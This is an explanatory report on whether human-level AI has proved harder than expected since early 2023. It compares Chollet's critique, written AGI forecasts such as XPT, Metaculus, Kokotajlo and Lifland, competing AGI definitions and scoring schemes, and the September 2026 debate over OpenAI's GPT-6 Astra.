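# Has human-level AI proved harder than expected since early 2023?

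## What the claim says and why it starts in early 2023

In early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, many people in and around the technology industry said that human-level AI was only a few years away. Human-level AI means, roughly, AI that can do any mental task a capable person can. When it is not confined to a few tasks, it is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Critics have since argued that the goal proved much harder to reach than expected. Their opponents reply that progress has been faster than most forecasts predicted.

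The best-known statement of the critics' claim comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras and spent nine years at Google. In August 2024 he gave a keynote at AGI-24, a conference in Seattle. The forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* introduces the talk, and the podcast service Metacast has a transcript. Chollet called February 2023 the peak of AGI hype, then discussed the weaknesses of the models behind it. "There's been basically no progress on these limitations since day one," he said. By "day one" he meant when such models were first used, more than five years earlier. His reason was that the models recall and adapt stored solutions and fail on unfamiliar problems, even simple ones.

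### The setting in early 2023

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine in February 2023, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one that first powered ChatGPT. Chollet recalled that people saw Bing Chat as the "Google killer" and said ChatGPT would make workers a hundred or a thousand times more productive. They thought AGI was a couple of years away and that one could "start the countdown in months". (His keynote puts GPT-4's release in February, a few weeks too early.)

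Models could now pass professional licensing exams, and this persuaded many people that software that passes the bar exam can be a lawyer and software that solves programming puzzles can be a software engineer. Chollet recalled predictions that lawyers, doctors and programmers would be out of work, perhaps within a year, and that most desk jobs would disappear. He pointed out that employment in the United States was higher when he spoke than at the time of those predictions.

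Chollet, a critic, was recalling eighteen months later what other people had said, and he named none of them. His account is decent evidence of the mood at the time, but weaker evidence of what any particular forecaster expected.

### Language models, benchmarks and saturation

The systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers set those numbers by making the network predict what comes next in huge amounts of text. A pretrained network is good at continuing a text but not yet much use as an assistant, so companies train it further, partly on people's judgements of its answers. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by using bigger networks, more text and more computing power.

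Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024 with o1 and o3, added another stage of training, called reinforcement learning. Developers give the model a problem whose answer they can check, usually in mathematics or programming, and let it make a great many attempts. Training then strengthens whatever led to the right answers. A model trained this way works through a problem at length before answering. Earlier models more or less had to give the first answer that came up, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI. Developers therefore train reasoning models differently from earlier ones, and users give them far more computing time per question.

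A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. It is saturated when the best systems score so high that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart. ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's puzzle tests, is saturated. The leading OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models of November 2026 all score 98.5% on it, according to *Results*, the score table of ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded.

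People disagree about what saturation proves. A model may have gained the ability the test was meant to measure, or it may have found another way to score. Chollet raised the second possibility about professional exams. Exam writers assume that candidates have not already seen the questions and answers, which is reasonable for people but unsafe for a system trained on much of the internet. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, a blog post from late 2024, argues that people test AI on what is easy to mark, such as passing the bar exam, and seldom on practising law, and that tasks that are easy to mark are also the easiest to train on.

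### Three claims in one

"Human-level AI has proved harder than expected" can mean that progress was slower than forecast, that it took more than making models bigger, or that important abilities are still missing. Chollet's keynote included all three claims. He mocked the countdown, said that nobody could reach general intelligence purely by scaling the current approach, and listed things that the models could not do.

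Any one of the claims can be true while the others are false. If forecasters had expected a new training method in 2024 and it arrived that year, progress would have taken more than bigger models, but it would not have been late. If bigger models were enough but chips and power stations came slowly, human-level AI would be late even though it required no new idea. Progress can also be fast while human-level AI is still far away. The *Second Thoughts* post compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which is moving very fast but still has most of the ocean ahead of it.

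Showing that progress was slower than forecast requires a forecast written down beforehand, with a date and an outcome that others can check. The loose talk of early 2023 barely qualifies, though its boldest version, "a couple of years" from February 2023, is easy to judge because it ends in early 2025. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, waited until September 2026, at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra, to say that it was not unreasonable to believe the AGI era had begun. The boldest forecasters were therefore wrong even by the judgment of a company with every reason to announce success, but this tells us little about anyone who named a later date.

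Predictions about jobs are harder to use because they combine a forecast of what AI can do with a forecast of how quickly people will adopt it. If an office has not replaced its lawyers, the AI might not be good enough, or the office might not have adopted it yet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in August 2026 that AI would take longer to become mainstream than he had expected. He said that changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize". Wright (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*, took this as a retreat. It may well be one, but only about how quickly people will adopt AI.

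Careful people still disagree about whether AI has progressed faster or slower than expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed eighteen months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction), AI researchers and the public had mostly underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies had overestimated it, and only slightly. A month later Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared influential projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and found that the models handled far shorter pieces of real research work than the projections implied. Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Todd relied largely on benchmark scores and company revenue, while Naam looked at everyday work inside two laboratories, and neither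 measured progress from early 2023.

The clearest evidence on whether progress took more than bigger models would be a case in which developers increased a model's size but kept the method the same. Chollet points to models such as GPT-4.5, which grew enormously but barely improved on his puzzles, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The arrival of o1 also supports him, since its long chains of reasoning came from a new training approach rather than greater scale, as *Second Thoughts* notes. Most experts surveyed for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited in the forum post on Chollet's keynote, also doubted that scale would be enough. Of the 475 surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their answers are predictions, though, and "current approaches" can be read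 narrowly or broadly.

It is hard to say what counts as scaling. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was a new method, but it was also a new use for computing power. 80,000 Hours describes companies increasing one ingredient until the returns fall off and then moving to the next: pretraining first, then training on human feedback, then reasoning and thinking time. That history can be read as showing that scaling failed and new ideas had to make up for it, or that scaling has worked all along. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

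The claim that important abilities are still missing rests on tasks that a person does easily and the best current system cannot do. Such evidence goes out of date quickly. Chollet said in the keynote that developers had probably already fixed many of the errors on his slides, although he expected a change of wording to bring them back. People can also easily mistake a lack of access for a lack of ability. The *Second Thoughts* post listed managing a room of eight-year-olds, troubleshooting an underperforming team and reminiscing with an old friend among the things that AI could not yet do. A reader replied that cameras, the team's email and the friend's old messages would solve most of that, and that intelligence was hardly the obstacle. The objection is strong against those examples but much weaker against another item on the list, a tightly plotted novel, because writing one requires no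 special access.

Success on a test cannot settle the question either, because it rules out only one of the abilities that might be missing. After GPT-6 Astra did very well on the third of Chollet's tests, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive, denied that it proved AGI, and predicted trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of language models, but the test's makers made a similar distinction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a "step-function change" in what models can do, but notes that the test's small game worlds have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

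Chollet's views show that claims about method and pace can diverge. In the abstract for a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still held that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization", which is a claim about method. But he has changed his mind about pace. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), citing a report in The Decoder, reports that in September 2026 he said progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, though his foundation declined to call Astra AGI. A month later, Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, still quoted his earlier claim that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years".

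### How the mood changed

- Early 2023: Bing Chat and GPT-4 follow ChatGPT, and people talk of AGI within a couple of years.
- August 2024: Chollet sees no progress on basic limitations; Marcus's keynote, outlined in Chartable's *Gary Marcus' keynote at AGI-24*, has a similar part.
- Late 2024: Critics speak of a plateau since GPT-4, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks AGI possible by 2026 or 2027.
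- December 2024: OpenAI's o3 appears, and Willison (2024) records Chollet calling it a "surprising and important step-function increase".
- January 2025: Altman says that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI.
- August 2025: After GPT-5, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, finds somewhat faster progress than before but no very large jumps.
- Late 2025: Doubt spreads, and forecasters on the site Metaculus end up expecting AGI more than two years later than they had in January.
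- February 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI release major new models on the same day, and many experts shorten their forecasts again.
- September 2026: OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman says "Welcome to the AGI era".
- November 2026: Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that outclasses human AI researchers in 2027.

The doubt of 2025 arose, 80,000 Hours explains, because training on checkable problems had not carried over to messier work as people had hoped. The new models got much better at mathematics and programming but still could not book a flight or organise an event. Even so, people's moods have been a poor guide to the technology's progress. 80,000 Hours also cites an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, on which the best available model improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Chollet's keynote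 and the talk of a plateau both came after that date.

Early 2023 is the natural starting point because the expectations in dispute date from then. Excitement about AI was also at a peak then, but forecasts made at a peak are not always too optimistic. Early 2025 was another peak, and most of the forecasts Todd checked from that year turned out too cautious.

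## Whose expectations to compare with

Whether human-level AI has proved harder than expected depends on whose forecast is used and when it was made. The written forecasts circulating around early 2023 ranged from 2027 to 2068. If human-level AI arrived in the early 2030s, it would be a few years after the earliest of these dates and more than thirty years before the latest.

### What forecasters had written down by early 2023

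The Forecasting Research Institute collected the most detailed set of forecasts in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers made predictions, debated them in teams and competed for prizes. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) sets out their answers about AI.

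One question asked how likely it was that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm, by a given year, that AGI exists. The median superforecaster said 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. For those years, the median expert said 3%, 45.5% and 85%, and the median AI specialist said 9%, 46% and 87%. People often quote the contrast between 1% and 9% for 2030, as the Forecasting Research Institute does in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, but only five AI specialists answered the question. All the groups thought AGI by 2030 was unlikely.

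The superforecasters and experts also estimated when a single system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, and learning an old Atari game from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097.

Between November 2022 and February 2023 the institute surveyed the participants again, so some of them answered after ChatGPT's release. It asked for the chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour, or would change the economy just as deeply. Superforecasters gave 13% and experts 25%. The superforecasters' earlier answers to the Bostrom question imply a much higher figure, since a straight line between their figures for 2050 and 2100 passes through about 42% in 2070. The two questions define AGI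 differently, which may explain part of the gap. But about 38% of the superforecasters also agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, while only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. Hadshar calls the forecasters' views inconsistent, which seems right. Even one group surveyed over one winter did not have a single expectation to compare with later progress.

Other forecasters expected AGI sooner. On 21 January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, which implies even odds around 2042. On Metaculus, where anyone can forecast, the medians at the end of October 2022 were 2028 for "weak" AGI and 2040 for "strong" AGI. Both medians are from the same site on the same day, so the twelve-year gap between them comes from the definitions.

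AI researchers expected a longer wait still, at least in the surveys that Hadshar collects. The median year for human-level machine intelligence was 2061 in a 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues, 2068 in a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and 2060 in a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. These surveys are a poor baseline for early 2023 because they are older than GPT-3, and because Grace and colleagues asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is more than matching a capable person. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, had already brought her median forward from 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022.

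The closest thing to a written record of the early-2023 excitement is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast. In December 2022, when he was at OpenAI, his median for AGI was 2027. Eli Lifland, who later worked with him, had given a median of about 2050 in July 2022.

It is harder to establish what the heads of the AI companies expected in 2023. The statements that 80,000 Hours quotes date from early 2025, when Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought "a country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three. The deadlines for those forecasts fall between 2027 and 2030, and the forecasts are not evidence of what either man expected in 2023, so they cannot show that the hopes of 2023 failed. Anthropic has also predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic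 predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

The reasons people gave matter as well as the years they predicted. Some teams in the 2022 tournament argued for late dates because models might stop improving predictably with size, so that AI would need new breakthroughs. Chollet makes much the same argument. If he is right that developers needed a new method, that would surprise people who had expected scaling to be enough, but it would be roughly what those teams expected.

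### How two forecasters moved their dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland are useful to follow because they have published their revised forecasts, with reasons, for years. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, AI companies automate their own research in 2027 and progress then speeds up enormously. The table gives each man's median forecast for AGI, the year by which he thought it as likely as not to arrive. The figures up to January 2026 come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Those for April 2026 follow from its later announcement that both medians were now about a year and a half earlier.

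| When he gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo began in February, persuaded mainly by an argument from Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. He suspected that a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. By November he was saying that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". Lifland gave more technical reasons. In July he corrected errors in the group's forecasting model and took account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and in November he based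 his dates on early results from a new model.

Part of the delay came from correcting an omission in the group's first model. As researchers use up the easy improvements to AI, each further improvement takes more work, so a company may need a good deal of help from AI just to keep its old pace. Including this effect added one to two years to the forecast, according to 80,000 Hours. The effect may well be real, but if so it already existed in April 2025, and the group would have given a later date then if it had thought of it.

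In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) focuses on a milestone called the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

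The forecasters relied heavily on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of programming task the model can complete with a given chance of success. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The forecasters had thought that the time horizon doubled every five and a half months. After METR revised its method and tested newer models, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete, four times out of five, tasks that take a person three years. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the requirement to one year. The update also mentions the fast-growing revenue of Anthropic's programming tool and the confidence of some researchers at AI companies, though it gives the researchers' confidence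 little weight.

The next update, in August 2026, moved the dates only slightly earlier but changed how the AI Futures Project reached them. The group had come to doubt that any particular time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It now gave most weight to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one (the speed that AI adds) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. That added speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

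Small disagreements about the inputs change that date considerably. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for one unusually strong model, imply a doubling time of about three and a half months, which gives late 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for the starting uplift, and with that value the same method gives spring 2030. He was struck that uplift, time horizons and company revenue led to nearly the same date in the full model. But he and his co-authors chose the inputs by judgement, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

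Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts were vague on this point, and the authors did not all interpret them the same way. Someone who expects regulation could therefore agree with every technical judgement in the update and still expect a later year. The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues is for a different milestone, AI that outclasses human AI researchers, which they expect in 2027.

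### What Chollet and other critics now expect

Chollet's revision is much less well documented. A commenter replying to intenex on Hacker News quoted what he said after GPT-6 Astra's results. When his foundation released ARC-AGI-3, its third puzzle test, people asked him how long a leading model would take to saturate it. He said about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted the test. Astra saturated it six months later, which is the basis for his "about 2x faster".

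The factor of two therefore compares six months with twelve on a single test, and does not measure progress towards AGI. Chollet's original answer had also allowed for a quicker result if companies targeted the test. The comparison relies on Astra's score of 99.9% with OpenAI's own supporting software; with ARC Prize's standard software, it scored 62.7%. Another commenter in the thread objected that six months and a year are not very different, and that real forecasting surprises tend to be much larger.

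Chollet did add that the speed of progress would surprise many people. Pixel Magazine reported that he now expects AGI sooner, but it gave neither the old year nor the new one, so the report does not show how much his forecast changed.

Marcus and Yann LeCun, another prominent sceptic of language models, used to think that AI able to do a human worker's job was decades away, if it would come at all. By 2025, both thought it was probably about ten years away, according to 80,000 Hours, which cites an article Helen Toner wrote that year on how short even "long" forecasts had become. The best-known sceptics had therefore moved to much earlier dates by the same year that enthusiasts were postponing theirs.

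### Why a postponed date is weak evidence

A critic can fairly point out that Kokotajlo, one of the most prominent people to predict AGI soon, postponed his median forecast by more than three years between January 2025 and January 2026. Over a longer period, though, his median has moved much earlier. The AI Futures Project reconstructs it as roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and by November 2020 it was 2030. Even after all the postponements, his January 2026 median was within a year of his late 2020 one.

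Lifland's forecasts show even more clearly how much the comparison depends on the starting point. He and Kokotajlo saw the same evidence in 2025, and both moved their forecasts later. But from 2022 to April 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two years later, while Lifland's moved about seventeen years earlier. A change in one person's forecast therefore doesn't prove that the problem was harder or easier than people had thought, since these two moved in opposite directions over the same period.

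Metaculus forecasters followed a similar course. Their median date for strong AGI moved from 2040 in October 2022 to July 2031 at the start of 2025, then to November 2033 a year later. AGI would therefore seem to be getting further away to someone who began following these forecasts in 2025, but approaching fast to someone who began just before ChatGPT's release.

The milestone can also change while the label stays the same. Kokotajlo's November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer change the outcome. In November 2023 he was forecasting when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. The group now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. The group reasonably puts these on one graph, but a change of a year or two between them may only reflect the different milestones.

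Several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, made a different mistake with *AI 2027*. They compared its old most likely year for AGI with output from the new model that was closer to a median, and reported the whole difference as a delay. The scenario is set in 2027 because its authors considered that the single most likely year. (In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland added that it was also close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.) A forecaster's most likely year can be much earlier than the median, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but might take many decades, which pulls the median later. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and Lifland's 2031. Kokotajlo's median had since slipped by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, so there was a real delay, but it was smaller than the newspapers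 reported.

A forecast date can move back even when the forecaster has learned nothing new about how hard the problem is. A forecaster might think that human-level AI, for as long as it has not arrived, has a 13% chance of arriving in the next twelve months. That gives it about a 50% chance of arriving within five years. If a year passes and it has not arrived, the 50% point is still five years away, so her date has moved back by a year.

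Kokotajlo's record looks a little like this, since his median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and about five years away in January 2026. But he did not postpone it steadily. He held to 2027 for two years and then moved the date back by more than three years within one year, for reasons he stated at the time. Some of those reasons were about AI itself. Pretraining had slowed, and progress had fallen short of his own scenario. By the group's grading in August 2026, AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. These two developments support the critics, who would do better to cite them directly than to cite the change of date.

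Several forecasters changing their views together also don't count as several pieces of evidence, because forecasters who read and talk to each other share mistakes as well as insights. Lifland helped persuade Kokotajlo to change his forecast in February 2025, and Kokotajlo changed it again that August after a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland had shortened his own forecast in 2024, at least partly because, as he recalls, he was spending a lot of time around people who expected AGI soon. In 2021 he had done the reverse, discounting short forecasts because he thought the field attracted people inclined to make them.

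### If human-level AI arrived in 2031

Suppose a system arrives in mid-2031 that everyone accepts as human-level AI and that meets each forecaster's own definition. The table compares that date with what people expected around early 2023.

| Forecaster | Expected year | Arrival in mid-2031 would be |
|---|---|---|
| Popular talk, February 2023 | about 2025 | six years late |
| Kokotajlo, December 2022 | 2027 | four years late |
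| Metaculus, strong AGI, October 2022 | 2040 | nine years early |
| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | nine years early |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | about 2042 | eleven years early |
| Tournament experts, October 2022 | 2046 | fifteen years early |
| Lifland, July 2022 | 2050 | nineteen years early |
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | 2060 | twenty-nine years early |
| Surveys of AI researchers, 2017 to 2019 | 2060 to 2068 | about thirty to thirty-seven years early |

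How early or late the same arrival would be by Metaculus forecasts depends on the date of the forecast. It would come nine years before the October 2022 median, match the early 2025 median almost to the month, and come more than two years before the January 2026 median. The weak AGI median of 2028, which would make the arrival three years late, is the wrong comparison because those forecasters were predicting something easier.

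A forecaster can miss the median without being wrong. Kokotajlo's median of 2027 meant that he gave even odds to a later year, so human-level AI arriving in 2031 would count little against his forecast. The tournament experts' 90% range began in 2029, so it included 2031, though only narrowly. The superforecasters' range began in 2035. Of the groups that published a range, only the superforecasters would have ruled out a date as early as 2031.

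The fair baseline depends on whom the critic is criticising. For criticism of the people who told lawyers and programmers in 2023 that they would soon be out of work, popular talk is the right comparison, and it favours the critics. As a general claim about what people expected, "harder than expected" should be checked against written forecasts, preferably those made by groups close to early 2023, since one can find an individual to support almost any year. Samotsvety's forecast and the institute's second survey are the closest in date, followed closely by the Metaculus medians from October 2022. Each has weaknesses. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technology or to distant dates. The Forecasting Research Institute found that they also underestimated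 AI on the tournament questions that have since closed.

By December 2026 only the popular countdown had run out. Kokotajlo's median year, 2027, and all the later years in the table were still to come, so the absence of human-level AI cannot yet count against any of the written forecasts. If OpenAI was right to declare the AGI era in September, even Kokotajlo's median was too late.

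## Which standard of human-level AI to use

By December 2026, the best AI models did not indisputably meet any of the main definitions of AGI. They fell short of the most demanding ones, and people disagreed about whether they met some of the looser ones. Either side can therefore win the argument over "harder than expected" by picking a convenient definition. The everyday meaning of "human-level" is closest to a definition that compares AI with ordinary people on each mental ability, without considering profit or cost or requiring genius. But it is only fair to judge a forecast by the definition the forecaster had in mind.

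### The main definitions

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s for a book about machines that could handle many kinds of problem. Most AI at the time could learn to handle only one. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, recounts this history and adds that a graduate student, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997 to little effect.

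The term "AGI" originally referred to breadth, and some people still use it that way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived with language models, because people could ask them for almost anything. Musser explains the reasoning in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* by contrasting a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. This use of the word is coherent, but it cannot be what forecasters meant in early 2023, because they already had such models and were predicting something still to come.

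Legg's own standard, which he calls "Minimal AGI", adds a level of ability, requiring AI to manage the sorts of mental task that people ordinarily can. Kahn objects that this leaves open which tasks and which people. In March 2026 Legg and his colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a more exact answer. They listed ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition, and proposed comparing AI on each one with a sample of adults who had at least a secondary education. To count as AGI, a system would have to match the median person on all ten. Existing tests did not yet cover five of the faculties well enough, so the researchers offered prizes for new ones.

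Demis Hassabis's standard for human-level AI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Bauschard, he also wants those abilities to be fairly consistent, so a system that did very well in one setting and very badly in another would not qualify. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes a test Hassabis has proposed. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Passing would be very strong evidence that a machine can invent, but failing would show little about whether it had reached human level, since almost everyone alive in 1911 would also have failed.

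ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This view comes from Chollet's theory of intelligence, in which what a system can already do matters less than how much experience it needs to learn something new.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this standard while performing badly at tasks nobody pays for. It could also reason as well as any accountant and still fail the standard if it needed constant supervision. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages.

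The strictest standard is the usual survey definition, which requires unaided machines to beat human workers at every task on both quality and cost. Small changes in its wording can move forecasts by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey in which researchers put the chance of such machines at 50% by 2047, but the chance of full automation of labour at 50% only by 2116.

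### Scoring a model like a person

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify "human-level" in *A Definition of AGI*. The group of more than thirty included both Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus. They define AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which test results tend to go together in people. The paper uses ten broad abilities, worth ten points each, and counts a score of 100 as AGI. It divides each ability into narrower ones and gives sample tasks. For planning, the AI has to fit a 14-day trip to three cities around the available flights and a friend's schedule. For adaptation, it has to sort cards by an unstated rule, learning only whether each attempt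 was right. For memory, someone might ask it about a conversation from the day before. People mark the answers by hand and can use better tests as they appear.

| Ability (ten points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
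| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are unusually useful for a comparison with early 2023 because they measure a model from that time and a later one by the same standard. GPT-5 gained thirty points in about two and a half years. Ten came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and thirteen came from reasoning and mathematics. Three abilities did not improve. Neither model could store new long-term memories, and neither earned any of the four points for not making up facts.

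At the same pace, a model would reach 100 in early 2029, but that projection isn't worth much because the score for storing memories was zero both times, so there is no trend to extend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten abilities equally, asking whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the abilities. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both models zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They point out that a model could score 90 with no lasting memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

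A harder question is whether workarounds should count. Developers make up for missing memory by giving a model very long inputs or letting it keep notes, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and think they hide the weaknesses. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman considers it a detail whether memories sit inside the network or on a scratchpad, provided the system learns from people and adapts to them. His view is more convincing in principle, since people also rely on notebooks and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. But the notes have to make up for the missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues made the testable prediction that long inputs would fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

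The standard from Hendrycks and colleagues is the closest to the everyday meaning of "human-level". In August 2026, their official web page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so models released since GPT-5 have no official score.

### How the best models measure up

Most of the evidence for late 2026 concerns GPT-6 Astra, the model that set off the argument that September.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
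|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Disputed | Brockman thinks AGI is here, but OpenAI launched Astra without a score on its own test of paid work |
| Surveys: every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Not met | One task that people do better or more cheaply is enough to fail, and skilled physical work supplies many |
| ARC Prize: any skill a person can learn, as efficiently | Not met | Astra learned small, unfamiliar games efficiently, but ARC Prize does not claim that this extends to every skill |
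| Hassabis: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Not met | In October 2026 Hassabis still thought AGI was two to three years away |
| Legg: what people can typically do | Disputed | In March 2026 models trailed average people at learning from experience and remembering; Brockman thinks written notes may be enough |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's abilities | Not met at the last official score | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100; later models have no official score |

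The verdict on ARC Prize's definition was closer than it looks. Before launching its third test, the foundation expected AI to need more moves than people even in games it solved, but Astra needed fewer than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also thinks a true AGI should be able to solve the test with the foundation's standard software, which Astra did not fully manage.

### Brockman's "AGI era" and Marcus's reply

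OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was confident partly because Astra could operate ordinary software through the screen, as an office worker does. Fortune (2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, but now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

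Brockman did not say what would count against his claim. In a press report quoted by Siegler, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His colleagues had given different answers days earlier, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI. Sam Altman said OpenAI was not quite there, but he expected an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought the company had come 80% of the way.

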